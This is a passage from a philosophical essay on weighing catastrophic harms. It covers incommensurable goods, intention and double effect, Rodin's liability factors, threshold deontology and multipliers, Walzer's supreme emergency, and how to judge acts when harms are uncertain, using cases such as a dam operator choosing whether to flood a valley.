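Germain Grisez, John Finnis and Joseph Boyle, who developed the new natural law theory, deny that the basic human goods share a scale. These goods include life and health, knowledge, friendship, and excellence in work and play. Writing on the ethics of killing in 1970, Grisez had already called the calculations that utilitarianism demands impossible. Moschella argues that if all goods had a common measure, one option would always offer everything the others offered and more. The others would lose their appeal, leaving nothing to choose between. But someone deciding whether to spend an evening with friends or finish a paper faces a real choice, because each option offers a benefit the other lacks.

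The theory does allow some comparisons. Killing is worse than wounding, and more of a good is better than less of the same good. Moschella therefore thinks that someone who can divert a trolley from five strangers to one has no real choice to make if they know nothing else about the people. The numbers are not enough to decide the case if the one person is your eight-year-old daughter or the five are escaped murderers. The dam operator, who knows nothing about the people in either place, could still compare 20 lives with 10,000.

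The obvious reply is that people compare different goods all the time. Patients accept a shorter life in return for less pain, and governments fund schools with money that could have gone to hospitals. A golfer who sees a child drowning in a water hazard should stop playing. Moschella agrees that the golfer should stop, but she says that the Golden Rule, the norm of treating others as we would want them to treat us, gives the golfer a conclusive reason to help without comparing the value of play with the value of life.

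That explanation seems to rely on the comparison it was meant to replace. If the child had only lost a ball in the water, the Golden Rule would not require anyone to abandon a game, because a ball matters so much less than a life. The argument from choice is also weaker than it looks. One option can be better overall without containing everything attractive about the other, so a person can know which is better and still feel drawn to the worse one. On the other side, governments do trade schools against hospitals, but they may be deciding what to put first rather than measuring anything. The theory's defenders have a stronger case against precise ratios between different goods, such as a tenfold margin of lives over liberty, than against the rough judgement that a life is worth more than a game.

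Moschella uses the theory to reinterpret the fourth condition. In her version, a person may accept a harm as a side effect if accepting it violates no other moral norm. When the harm falls on other people, the main norm is fairness. The tactical bomber should ask whether he would still bomb the factory if it stood beside a camp holding prisoners from his own side. If he would not, he is giving the civilians too little weight. This is a good test for bias towards one's own people, but it still needs some sense of scale. Her example of an unfair raid is an attack on a tiny, strategically unimportant factory in a crowded city, and she would presumably judge an attack on a vital factory differently.

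### Whether intention affects permissibility

Some philosophers accept that the tactical bomber may proceed and the terror bomber may not, but deny that intention explains the difference. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She argued that it would be very odd to tell him it depends on his intention, because he should decide by considering the factory, the children and the war rather than by examining his own mind.

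T. M. Scanlon explains why the doctrine might still look attractive. According to Moschella, Scanlon distinguishes between using a principle to decide what is permissible and using it to criticise how someone reasoned. Suppose he has promised to sell you his house but sells it to someone else for more money. His motive is selfish, but the sale is wrong because it breaks his promise. Similarly, he thinks terror bombing is wrong because it falls outside the exception that permits deadly force in war. That exception doesn't refer to the pilot's intentions. It covers only attacks that bring a military advantage, such as destroying weapons, and only if they harm as few noncombatants as possible and in proportion to that advantage.

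Moschella replies that Scanlon has not explained why the exception should stop there. Killing civilians might also end a war quickly, so unless the limit refers to intention, it looks designed to produce the answer he wants. She imagines someone diverting a trolley from five people towards one, a politician with harmful policies. In the first case the person diverting it wants only to save the five, and in the second they also want the politician dead. Moschella thinks only the first act is right, and asks what that person could honestly tell the politician's widower.

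The widower would surely have more to resent in the second case. It is much less clear that the act itself is impermissible, since forbidding it would mean telling a person with a bad motive to let five people die. Moschella's cases seem to support Scanlon's distinction between judging acts and judging agents at least as well as they support her own view.

A better reply to Thomson and Scanlon may be to ask what justification is available for the raid rather than about the pilot's state of mind. Destroying the factory is a reason for the raid that does not depend on anyone's death, and even a pilot who hates the civilians has that reason. Bombing a residential district with no military target has no such justification. This version keeps Quinn's objection to using people and gives Thomson's pilot an answer based on facts outside his own mind.

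Intentions would still matter in planning. Bennett thought the two pilots were more alike than they seem, because each skilfully follows a course that he knows will end in civilian deaths. Moschella responds that the tactical bomber will choose a more accurate bomb, or an hour when fewer people are nearby, if he can, while the terror bomber would have no reason to do either. The two raids were identical only because the example gave the pilots no other options. A commander who can't foresee every situation therefore has good reason to care which aim the crew is pursuing.

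### When nobody intends the harm

Most catastrophic risks, unlike terror bombing, involve no intent to harm. Suppose a town builds a dam to generate electricity, knowing that the dam might burst and destroy a village below. Building a dam is a neutral or good act. The residents want electricity, not a flood, and a flood would not produce any electricity. The project therefore satisfies the first three conditions whether the chance of a burst is one in a million or one in two. The same is true of a company that develops dangerous AI for its benefits. In such cases, only the proportionality condition can separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

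The rest of the doctrine does explain why these risks can be justified at all. Moschella argues that absolute prohibitions can apply only to intended harm, since every choice damages or neglects some good as a side effect. The same reasoning applies to risk. Driving to work might kill a pedestrian, so an absolute ban on risking anyone's death would forbid most ordinary activities.

Intention can also distinguish two acts that carry the same risk. A marksman who shoots at an innocent person from so far away that he has only a 1% chance of hitting her is trying to kill her. A driver who creates the same chance of hitting someone is not trying to kill anyone, and may have an adequate reason for the journey. An agent can also intend a risk without intending the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation does not merely foresee a risk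 of death, because she tries to save the patient by imposing that risk in place of a greater one. The same is true of a parent who throws a child from a burning building. The doctrine cannot explain why these acts are permissible by calling the risk a side effect. A more likely explanation is that the person who bears the risk also stands to benefit. Threats are a separate case, and Finnis, Boyle and Grisez condemned nuclear deterrence because they thought it involved a real intention to kill innocent people.

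Roughley argues that when intention seems to affect blame, the effect often comes from probability. People tend to aim at results they think they can achieve, while the side effects they accept may be likely or very unlikely. Intended harms therefore tend to be more probable, and we hold people more responsible for results they expected because they had more control over them. If one bomber intends to kill civilians and another only foresees their deaths, but both are certain that the same civilians will die, Roughley sees no difference in their responsibility.

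He finds support in English law. In 1974 the House of Lords considered the case of Mrs Hyam, who had poured petrol through a rival's letter box and set it alight to frighten her, killing the rival's daughters. The judges disagreed about what "intention" meant, but none denied that knowingly taking a high enough risk of causing death could be murder. Later English decisions raised the standard, requiring that the defendant foresaw the result as virtually certain. Under either rule, the court must ask how likely the defendant thought death was, even if she was not aiming at it.

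The Catholic lists of what makes a reason proportionate also include probability, but only that of the bad effect. The more likely the harm is, the weightier the reason a person needs. The lists don't include a rule for how much to discount a benefit that may never arrive. The operator of the overflowing dam needs such a rule to weigh 20 certain deaths against a possible rescue. So did those who defended the bombing of Hamburg, since the people in the city were certain to suffer and the number of lives a shorter war would save was an estimate.

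Under Moschella's fairness test, the town's residents consider whether they would accept the new dam if they lived in the village below it. If they would refuse, building it is unfair to the villagers. Many of them would probably accept one chance in a million of a burst and refuse one in a hundred, so they would still have to decide how small the chance must be.

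## When preventing a greater harm overrides a right

The villagers below the new dam might refuse every level of risk the town proposes, and there is no time to ask the 20 people in the side valley for their consent. Harming people who are not liable to be harmed and have not consented requires a lesser-evil justification. Philosophers who accept such justifications disagree about how much greater the harm prevented must be than the harm caused, and about whether someone who has such a justification may still decline to act on it.

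### What the victim is still owed

Rodin imagines a man who knocks over a bystander, bruising his ribs, while running to save an infant at the edge of a precipice. The rescuer acts rightly, but many philosophers would say that he infringes the bystander's right not to be hurt. They reserve the word "violates" for cases with no justification. Like the workman on the side track, the bystander may be owed compensation, or at least an apology. Cook's master's thesis, *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (2017), similarly argues that someone who tortured one innocent person to save a whole city from torture would have done the right thing overall, but should still make amends to the victim.

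The victim may be entitled to more than amends. Rodin considers a pilot whose bombing raid is justified even though it will kill civilians. McMahan thinks this justification means the pilot is not liable to defensive force. Rodin disagrees, and compares the pilot to a man who is morally required to give money to Oxfam and overdraws his account to do so. The bank can still demand its money back, since his duty to Oxfam is none of its business. Similarly, Rodin argues, the pilot's mission does not cancel the civilians' right to defend themselves, although the good at stake may mean they ought not to exercise that right. On this view, a valley resident who shot the dam operator to keep the gates shut would not violate her rights, but he might still act wrongly because keeping them shut would endanger the town.

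Rodin argues that someone may burn an acre of another person's land to stop a wildfire from engulfing five acres, but may not intentionally kill one innocent person to save five. Part of the reason is that the landowner's right becomes a claim to repayment, whereas a person who has died can't be compensated, so nothing remains of their right. Rodin cites *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), in which an English court rejected necessity as a defence for two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy, even though it was reasonable to think that everyone would otherwise have died.

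Unintended deaths cannot be compensated either, so Rodin concludes that the accepted rules of war are much too lenient about killing civilians as a side effect. He allows some foreseeable deaths, such as those on a new road. The planner knows that some people will die in collisions, but the people at risk choose to drive, benefit from the road and can vote on how much risk to accept. Civilians living near a military target usually have no such choice, benefit or vote.

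This argument applies to both sides of the comparison. If the dam bursts, nobody can compensate the 10,000 people in the town either. The finality of death is a reason not to drown the valley and also not to let the town drown, so it cannot explain why the operator would have to save many more than 20 people to outweigh killing 20. To explain that, Rodin has to rely on other distinctions, such as the one between doing harm and allowing it.

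### Rodin's fourteen factors

That distinction is one of fourteen factors that Rodin thinks determine both liability and lesser-evil justifications. Eight concern the person who threatens harm, and six concern the person who causes harm in averting the threat, which he calls defensive harm. Most of them come in pairs:

| | Person who threatens harm | Person who averts it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Size of the threatened harm | Size of the defensive harm |
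| Probability | Chance that the threatened harm will occur if nobody prevents it | Chance that the defensive harm will avert it |
| Responsibility | Responsibility for the threat | Responsibility for the threat |
| Agency | Whether they do the harm or allow it | Whether they do the harm or allow it |
| Intention | Whether they intend the harm or only foresee it | Whether they intend the harm or only foresee it |
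| Special duties | Aggravating circumstances, such as a duty of care | Existing duties of care |
| Justification | Any justification for the threatened harm | |
| Proximity | How closely their conduct is connected to the harm, in time and causation | |

Only the two factors in the second row are probabilities. At the dam, the first is p, the chance of a burst. The second is the chance that opening the gates would save the dam, which was 100% in the earlier calculations. If it were only 50%, opening the gates would prevent 10,000 × p × 0.5 = 5,000p expected deaths. With the tenfold margin, p would then have to exceed 4%, twice the original figure, because the 20 people would drown whether or not the plan worked.

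Rodin thinks these factors work differently in the two kinds of justification. A lesser-evil justification requires a threatened harm that has some chance of happening, while the other factors only add or remove weight. A liability justification requires that the person harmed is responsible for a threat to someone's rights.

Numbers also matter differently under the two justifications. Rodin regards the limit on total harm to liable people, which McMahan applied to the Falklands, as part of the lesser-evil judgement. In one of McMahan's examples, 500 soldiers are holding ten innocent people prisoner. Rodin thinks each soldier could be liable to lethal force, but that killing all 500 would be wrong because the total harm would be too great.

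Benefits to other people can support a lesser-evil justification, though they hardly affect liability. Rodin excludes benefits that come from the unintended harm itself. In his example, a transplant surgeon wants to drive home through town at 200 miles per hour and reasons that if he kills a pedestrian, he can use the organs to save a patient. That patient's life does not justify the risk. If the surgeon were instead hurrying to fetch his wife for an operation only she could perform, the life she would save could count.

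The last difference concerns degrees. If someone wrongfully threatens to cause you a $1,000 loss, Rodin thinks they are liable to $1,000 of harm, or $500 if the loss has a 50% chance of happening. With deadly threats, he thinks even a small probability can make the attacker fully liable to lethal force. That conclusion doesn't apply to the dam operator's case, because the people in the valley are not attacking anyone.

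Rodin's list helps identify considerations that a count of deaths leaves out. He doesn't assign them weights, so two people could agree on all fourteen and still disagree about whether to open the gates.

### The threshold as a rule

Absolutists avoid the problem of weights by holding that some constraints never give way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates this position with Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Threshold deontologists think constraints give way only when the harm to be prevented is large enough. In the simplest version of their view, the threshold is the same for every constraint. In the sliding-scale version, it rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so stepping on a baby could be justified only by preventing a far greater harm than would justify stepping on a snail.

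The multiplier k from the dam example lets us write the sliding-scale version as a rule. Let H be the harm an act causes to people who are not liable, and P the harm it prevents. The act is permissible only if

P > k × H

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how the agent causes the harm. It is higher when the agent intends the harm as a means than when the harm is a side effect, and higher for doing harm than for allowing it. When the outcomes are uncertain, the simplest approach is to use expected harms for P and H, as in the dam calculations. The rule says "only if" because the act must also be necessary.

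Philosophers who give figures for k usually offer them as illustrations. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, suppose that saving three people might justify killing one as a side effect, and that saving 100 might justify killing one as a means. Thomas Nagel, whom Cook quotes, suggested 50 for deliberately killing an innocent person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses 1,000 as an example for torture. If k were 3, the dam operator could open the gates when the chance of a burst exceeded 0.6%, compared with 2% under the tenfold margin.

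The encyclopedia also raises the worry, citing Amartya Sen, that sliding-scale threshold deontology may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that puts extra weight on the harm an agent causes. An agent who multiplied the harm she would cause by k and then chose the option with the smaller total would be following much the same rule. But a threshold deontologist can say that the victim is owed amends, and that passing the threshold makes an act permissible but not obligatory. Someone who must always choose the smaller total would be required to perform the act.

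### Where the line falls

The most common objection is that no value of k can be justified. Anthony Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (1992), imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless you murder someone. Most deontologists who are not absolutists would forbid the murder if there was one hostage and permit it if there were 400. Somewhere in between, the act has to change from wrong to right, and Ellis asks what could explain why this happens at, say, 27 hostages instead of 26. He thinks nothing could, because deontologists hold that murder is wrong in itself, not because of its consequences, so they have no scale on which to compare that wrongness with consequences. He calls the suggestion that a wise person would simply use good judgement "little more than bluff and rhetoric".

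Ellis contrasts this with breaking the speed limit to take someone having a heart attack to hospital. People may disagree about how fast is too fast, but speed limits exist to protect life. The rule and the exception therefore have the same purpose, and we know which facts matter.

In *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Alexander directs a similar objection at the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who defends thresholds. Alexander also describes cases near the threshold, assuming in each that torturing an innocent person is permissible only if it will save at least 100 lives. Cook sets out these cases and tries to answer them.

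In one case, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb. The police torture his innocent mother until he tells them where one hostage is. Only 99 are now in danger, which is too few to justify torture, so it seems the police must stop. They will then have tortured her to save one person, even though they needed the danger to all 100 to justify starting. Cook replies that the police should continue, because saving all 100 justifies the torture from start to finish. Cook says that if the terrorist stopped talking after revealing where 50 hostages were, the torture was never permissible. That may be true given all the facts, but the police could still have been justified by the evidence they had when they began.

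Cook's reply awkwardly implies that if a second team took over when one hostage was left, they could continue only because of rescues that had already happened. A ratio handles this better than a fixed number of lives. If finding each hostage causes the mother about the same amount of suffering, the harm still to come and the lives still to save shrink together, so stopping after one rescue makes no sense.

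Alexander's next case has only 99 hostages, all in one place. The police lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb to bring the number to 100, then torture the mother and save everyone. The man may benefit, since the explosion might have injured him where he was before. Cook argues that luring him is wrong because it uses him to make the torture permissible, and because saving 100 lives is only just enough to justify the torture alone, so it can't also justify a second wrong. We could also refuse to count any danger that the police create to reach the threshold.

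In the third case there are 100 hostages again, but the police torture both the terrorist's innocent brother and sister because they are not sure that torturing one will be enough. Alexander asks whether the police violate the rights of both or only one, and if one, which. Under the rule above, H includes both tortures, so the police would need to save at least 200 people. With only 100 hostages to save, their plan as a whole is unjustified, and both siblings can reasonably complain of it.

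These replies remove much of the oddity but don't explain where the line should be. Cook suggests replacing the line with a range. For example, killing one person might be wrong if it saved fewer than 50 people, optional if it saved between 50 and 100, and required if it saved more. He would find the ends of the range by consulting people's common-sense moral intuitions. That leaves two points to explain instead of one, and Ellis had already objected that if everyone agreed on 50 and nobody could say why, the agreement would be "an utterly bizarre mystery".

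In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Moore (2018) replies to Alexander that the most stringent obligation prevails. On that view, a threshold is the point at which the obligation to save people becomes more stringent than the obligation not to harm someone. This is a good answer to the charge that deontologists invented thresholds to escape counterexamples, but it is less helpful for choosing a value for k, which still requires a way to compare how stringent the obligations are.

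Ellis seems right that nobody has shown why k should have one value instead of another. Consequentialists can set k at 1, and absolutists can say that no value is high enough, but most people reject what those positions imply in some cases. When a catastrophe is certain, the exact value often doesn't matter. Killing one person to save 100 million is permissible whether k is 3, 50 or 1,000. But if the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-million chance of happening, killing that person prevents 100 expected deaths, which makes it permissible if k is 3 or 50 but not if k is 1,000.

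### Permission or duty

Most deontologists think that a bystander may divert the trolley from five people to one but need not. Helen Frowe argued in 2018 that the bystander must. In Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's summary, she starts from the premise that we must minimise harm to others when we can do so without violating anyone's rights or making an unreasonable sacrifice. Diverting the trolley infringes the one person's right but doesn't violate it, and it doesn't require an unreasonable sacrifice from the bystander.

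Some philosophers reply that becoming a killer is an unreasonable cost. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer side with Frowe against this reply but reject her first premise. Frowe accepts that the reasons for and against diverting the trolley could be exactly balanced, so that the bystander could do either. Saving one extra leg would then settle the matter, so such cases should be rare. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer think the reasons are often only roughly balanced, so that a small addition to one side would not settle the matter.

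They illustrate this with a choice of career. If two law firms offer identical jobs, a slightly higher salary at one settles the choice. But someone torn between law and philosophy could stay torn even if the law firm raised its offer a little. They think the choice between saving five people and respecting the workman's right is more like the choice between law and philosophy. A sixth life would be a further reason to act, but it need not settle the question.

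In their model, if saving at least N people makes it permissible to infringe a right, then saving more than M × N people can make it required, where M is greater than 1. They use M = 5 as an example. If the death is a side effect and N is 3, diverting the trolley is optional when it saves 3 to 15 people and required when it saves more. If the bystander would have to push someone in front of the trolley and N is 100, pushing is optional when it saves 100 to 500 people. They claim only that their proposal is at least as plausible as Frowe's, which is enough to show that she needs a further argument.

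The model has striking results for catastrophes. Suppose that the only way to stop a disease from killing 100 million people will kill some others who would have survived it. Suppose also that the same ratios hold however many people the act kills, which goes further than the model does:

- If the deaths are a side effect, the act is permissible when it kills up to about 33 million people and required when it kills fewer than about 6.7 million.
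- If the deaths are a means, it is permissible up to 1 million and required below 200,000.

Frowe's principle, with the same values of N, would require the act whenever it was permissible. The two views therefore disagree only when the act would kill a very large number of people. If the act would kill one person, both views require it, even if the agent has to kill that person as a means. Many people who believe in a threshold would find that duty hard to accept. They would also doubt that ratios suited to trolley cases still hold for millions of deaths.

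Uncertainty restores some of the freedom to refuse. If the disease had only one chance in ten million of spreading, stopping it would prevent ten expected deaths, and killing one person as a side effect would be permissible but not required. The agent's role could remove that freedom, since Rodin points out that an existing duty of care can affect whether preventing a harm is optional or required. The dam operator, whose job is to protect the town, probably has less freedom to refuse than a passer-by standing next to the controls.

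### Supreme emergency

Michael Walzer made the best-known attempt to describe a threshold for catastrophe in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that a political community may override the rights of innocent people when it faces a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrowed from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and of an exceptionally terrible kind, beyond the ordinary evil of losing a war.

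Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. After France fell in 1940, Britain could strike directly at Germany only with bombers, which rarely hit anything smaller than a city at night. An official study in August 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who reported reaching their target had come within five miles of it. By February 1942, crews had orders to aim at built-up areas. Walzer thought that deliberately bombing civilians might have been defensible while a Nazi victory seemed close, but that the danger was no longer imminent once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war. The exemption therefore does not cover most of the bombing, including the raid on Hamburg in 1943.

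In the rule's terms, the test about the nature of the danger ensures that P is enormous. Imminence is partly a test of probability and partly one of necessity, since a distant danger may never arrive and leaves time to find another way to prevent it. Neither test measures how likely the bombing was to work. Walzer recognised this when he described the decision as a wager of a certain crime against an immeasurable evil. The bombers' inaccuracy matters to that wager because raids that did little to weaken Germany still killed civilians.

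C. A. J. Coady objects that the exemption unfairly favours states. If a government may kill civilians to save its community, a stateless people facing destruction could claim the same permission for terrorism. He also thinks the idea of a supreme emergency is so elastic that leaders will apply it to dangers much less serious than Nazism. This second objection is a good reason to keep the exemption out of any rule that governments apply to themselves, though it does not show that the exemption is unjustified.

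Daniel Statman argues that the supreme emergency exemption has no moral basis. *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* (Benbaji, 2010) explains his objection with a small, decent country that can escape extermination only by using weapons of mass destruction against a large aggressor. As people usually understand the exemption, the small country may use them even if it kills more innocent people than it saves. That can't be the lesser evil if we count lives. Self-defence can justify killing more people than are saved, since a victim may kill ten culpable attackers to save himself, but it doesn't justify killing the aggressor's children and street cleaners, who are not responsible for the threat.

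Benbaji defends the lesser-evil explanation by arguing that violations of rights make an outcome worse than the same harm without them, and that dehumanising violations are the worst kind. A killing is dehumanising when the killer acts on the belief that the victim has no moral worth and thinks that the killing promotes some good. The small country's attack would be terrible but not dehumanising, so it could be a lesser evil than the extermination it prevents.

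The theory gives Benbaji the verdict he wants, but it makes the special reason for overriding other people's rights depend on what the killers believe. If the aggressor accepted that the small country's people had rights but planned to exterminate them merely to take their land, that reason would disappear, even though the victims would lose just as much. Benbaji also acknowledges another objection but leaves it for a different essay. If mass killing is permissible to prevent dehumanisation on a massive scale, killing a few civilians should be permissible to prevent it on a small scale, and the exemption would no longer be limited to emergencies.

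The exemption is also limited to evils that people commit. Suppose an asteroid is about to kill hundreds of thousands of people in New York, and the United States can save them only by diverting it to Libya. Benbaji says the exemption does not permit this, because an asteroid does not dehumanise anyone. But he still gives accidents some weight, since he would allow a sociopath to subject an innocent scientist to a dehumanising interrogation if nothing else could prevent an accidental nuclear catastrophe.

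## Weighing harms whose probabilities are known

When engineers can give the dam operator a realistic probability of a burst, the operator could compare expected harm with expected good, as in the earlier calculations. The philosopher Patrick Tomlin considers this the natural proposal but argues that it is flawed. He also complains that much philosophical writing on proportionality avoids the question. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* (Chapa, 2022), he points out that philosophers usually assume "perfect knowledge" of the attack and the available defences, which hardly any real defender has.

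The simple comparison can go wrong even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Cases with no agreed probability raise further problems.

### Judging by the facts or by the evidence

Chapa imagines a commander who chooses a plan he expects to kill 10 noncombatants over one he expects to kill 100. The objective is important enough to justify 10 deaths. For reasons he could not have foreseen, the chosen plan kills 100 people, and the other would have killed only 10. As with the strike on the warehouse, his choice was permissible on the evidence and impermissible on the facts. Chapa thinks the evidence matters when we assess the commander's character or blame, and the facts matter when we assess whether the resulting harms were just. Only the evidence can guide the commander's choice, because he doesn't yet know how many people each plan would actually kill.

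It is tempting to define an evidence-relative justification as acting on reasonable beliefs that would justify the act if they were true. Underwood (2019), in *Moral Reasoning and Action in War*, finds a definition of this kind in McMahan's earlier work and uses a case of Derek Parfit's to show why it fails. A hundred miners are underground in one of two shafts while flood water rises. The rescuers do not know which shaft, and they can close only one of three gates:

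| | Miners are in shaft A | Miners are in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Close gate 1 | 100 saved | None saved |
| Close gate 2 | None saved | 100 saved |
| Close gate 3 | 90 saved | 90 saved |

If each shaft is equally likely, gates 1 and 2 each save 50 people on average, and gate 3 saves 90. The rescuers should clearly close gate 3, even though they know that one of the other gates would save more people. Gate 3 is best only because they are uncertain where the miners are, and they should switch to gate 1 only if they become more than 90% sure that the miners are in shaft A. Comparing expected deaths gives the right answer here, which is a strong point in its favour.

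If the rescuers could find out where the miners were, they could save all 100 instead of 90, so it would be worth waiting for the answer if fewer than ten people would die because of the delay. Chapa argues that armed forces have a duty to improve their commanders' predictions, because better predictions make it more likely that an attack that is proportionate on the evidence will also be proportionate on the facts.

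Bomber commanders have had real frequencies to work with. Air forces measure accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half the bombs land. This was roughly 1,200 feet for American bombers in the Second World War. By the 1991 Gulf War, it was about 30 feet for unguided bombs in peacetime tests. Chapa cites an estimate that in the earlier war it took 108 bombers and 648 bombs to have a 96% chance of hitting one German power plant twice. A commander with those figures knew that most of the bombs would miss, but not how far or in which direction, so he could estimate his chance of success much better than the number of civilians he would kill.

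### Whose deaths are in the total

A simple total of expected deaths also ignores liability. Underwood discusses a defender trying to save 100 innocent people from ten others who are responsible for the threat but not to blame for it. She has two options:

- Kill all ten, with a 99% chance of saving the 100.
- Kill one of the ten, which is certain to save the 100 but will also kill two innocent bystanders as a side effect.

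If failure would mean that all 100 die, the first option leads to 11 expected deaths and the second to three. Underwood still thinks it is clear that the defender should choose the first. The earlier tenfold margin supports him, because if each bystander's death counts ten times as much as any other death, the weighted total is 11 for the first option and 21 for the second.

Often the defender also doesn't know who is liable. In another of Underwood's cases, adapted from McMahan, a man's car breaks down near a prison from which his identical twin, a murderer, has just escaped. Unaware of the escape, the man walks to a house to ask for a telephone. The resident, who has heard a warning about the murderer, mistakes the man for him and takes aim.

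Let p be the probability that the man at the door is the murderer, and suppose the resident is alone and will certainly die if it is. If the man is the murderer, shooting him saves one innocent life and kills someone who is liable. If he is the twin, shooting him kills an innocent person and saves nobody. So shooting saves p innocent lives on average and takes 1 − p. With the tenfold margin, the resident may shoot only if

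p > 10 × (1 − p)

which means that p must exceed 10/11, or about 91%. If four people in the house would otherwise die, the condition becomes 4p > 10 × (1 − p), and p needs to exceed only about 71%. The multiplier is still arbitrary, but the calculation turns a judgement about how much worse it is to kill an innocent person into a standard of proof, and that standard falls as the number of people in danger rises.

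Strong evidence against the twin does not take away his right to life. Underwood argues that the resident does not lose his right either, since it would be intolerable to treat him as an unjust attacker for acting on a reasonable belief. If so, neither man is liable, and killing either one on a false belief wrongs him just as much when the belief meets the standard of proof.

### Water damage and Russian roulette

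Rodin uses two cases to illustrate his view that a low probability reduces liability for financial losses but not for deadly threats. In the first, your neighbour's faulty watering system threatens to do $100 of damage to your new carpet. If the damage is certain, you may do $100 of damage to the system to prevent it. If the chance is only 10%, you may do less, and multiplying the damage by its probability would put the limit at $10.

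In the second case, someone is about to play Russian roulette with you, using a gun with ten chambers, one of them loaded. The chance of death is also 10%, so the expected harm is a tenth of a death. Rodin thinks it would still be permissible to kill the person to stop him, just as it would be if all ten chambers were loaded.

He again appeals to the difference between death and losses that money can compensate. The damage you may do to protect a carpet rises gradually with the risk to the carpet, but someone who threatens a life becomes liable to lethal force once the risk of death reaches a minimum threshold. That threshold has to be higher than the risk posed by ordinary driving, or any pedestrian would be permitted to kill a passing motorist in self-defence.

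However, the cases differ in culpability as well as in the kind of loss. The owner of the watering system may only have been careless, while the man with the gun is risking someone's life for no good reason. Even when nothing is uncertain, we accept that a victim may kill ten culpable attackers to save himself, which is the same ratio as one death to prevent a tenth of an expected death. Anyone who gives a culpable attacker's death a low enough weight can therefore multiply harms by their probabilities and still permit lethal force against the man with the gun.

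This explanation seems at least as good as Rodin's for the ten-chamber gun. The two views would differ more clearly for a gun with 1,000 chambers. Someone who multiplies could permit killing the gun's owner only if they would also let a victim kill 1,000 culpable attackers to save himself. Rodin's answer would instead depend on whether a 0.1% risk reaches the threshold.

### The two skiers

Uncertainty is a particular problem for absolutists about killing innocent people, who reject every multiplier. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, describes a dilemma that several earlier writers had raised. If any risk of breaking a prohibition makes an act wrong, nothing is permissible, not even driving to work. But if an act is wrong only when it is certain to break the prohibition, everything is permissible, because nothing is ever quite certain.

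An absolutist could respond by choosing a probability between those extremes. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue against this solution with the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. He may be a murderer who is doing it on purpose, or an innocent man who has no idea what is about to happen.

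Suppose an absolutist permits shooting him only if he is at least 95% likely to be acting on purpose. Now suppose there are two skiers on separate slopes, each threatening ten different people and each 96% likely to be a murderer. A marksman may shoot either of them. But if the evidence about one has no bearing on the other, the chance that both are murderers is

0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216

or about 92%. Shooting both therefore falls below the threshold, even though shooting each one passes. A higher standard of evidence only delays the problem. If each skier is 99% likely to be a murderer, the same thing happens with six of them. The probabilities do not always combine this way, though. If the two skiers are known accomplices who are either both guilty or both innocent, the chance that both are guilty is still 96%.

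An absolutist might reply that permissions often don't combine. A guest may take either of the last two slices of cake without being entitled to both. That reply fails if the marksman has a duty to save the people below. He ought to shoot the first skier to save ten people and ought to shoot the second to save ten others, yet the threshold forbids him to shoot both.

In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty: A Reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend thresholds by asking why the prohibition exists. If it exists because each person is entitled to object to certain treatment, we should apply the threshold to each person separately. Neither skier can object that the evidence against him is too weak, because it is 96% for each. Nobody has an objection based on the 92%, since the two skiers together are not a further person whom the marksman might wrong.

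This seems a good answer to the original case, and it matches how criminal courts work. A court convicts each defendant on the evidence against that defendant, even though over thousands of trials it will almost certainly convict someone innocent.

Aboodi's reply is harder to accept when many people are shot. If a marksman shoots 100 skiers who are each 96% likely to be murderers, he should expect to kill four innocent people, and the chance that he kills at least one is about 98%, though he may not know which skiers are innocent. An absolutist who accepts the reply has to explain why this is different from knowingly killing innocent people. He would have to say that what each victim can object to depends on the evidence about that victim, and that a statistic about the whole group gives the victim no extra complaint.

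If a factory exposes one neighbour to a 1-in-1,000 chance of death every day, he has about a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 days. He can object to the whole series even if he would have tolerated any one day of it. If the factory exposes a different person each day, the chance that someone dies is still about 63%, but nobody has faced more than a 1-in-1,000 risk. On an account based purely on individual objections, the first policy may be wrong and the second acceptable. A safety regulator would probably worry about both. Someone who approves small risks one at a time may end up accepting a total risk they would have rejected at the start. The same problem arises with a series of AI releases.

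### Weighting reasons by probability

Adding up expected harms avoids the problem of the two skiers, because if the case for shooting each is strong enough, the case for shooting both is twice as strong. Some deontologists have therefore borrowed from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Seth Lazar, whom Underwood treats as the main example of this approach, wants to keep constraints and liability while using probabilities to compare acts.

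The calculation has four steps:

1. List the available acts and the ways the world might be.
2. For each act in each of those possible worlds, give a number for how strongly the moral reasons would support doing it.
3. Multiply each number by the probability that the world is that way if the agent does the act.
4. Add up the results for each act and compare the totals.

The numbers can reflect the agent's part in a harm, her duties and whether the victim is liable, as well as how good the outcomes are. For the dam operator, each death she causes might count as −10, and each death she fails to prevent as −1. Opening the gates then scores 20 × −10 = −200, and leaving them shut scores −10,000p. Opening is better if p exceeds 2%, the same threshold that the tenfold margin gave.

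The simplest version would require the act with the best total, but most deontologists think we may refuse to do what is best if it would cost us too much. Lazar's rule, called COST, allows for this. An act is permissible on the agent's evidence if no other act is better supported by her probability-weighted reasons. It is also permissible if every better act has one of two features:

- it would involve unreasonable extra expected costs to the agent;
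- it is better only because of expected benefits to the agent.

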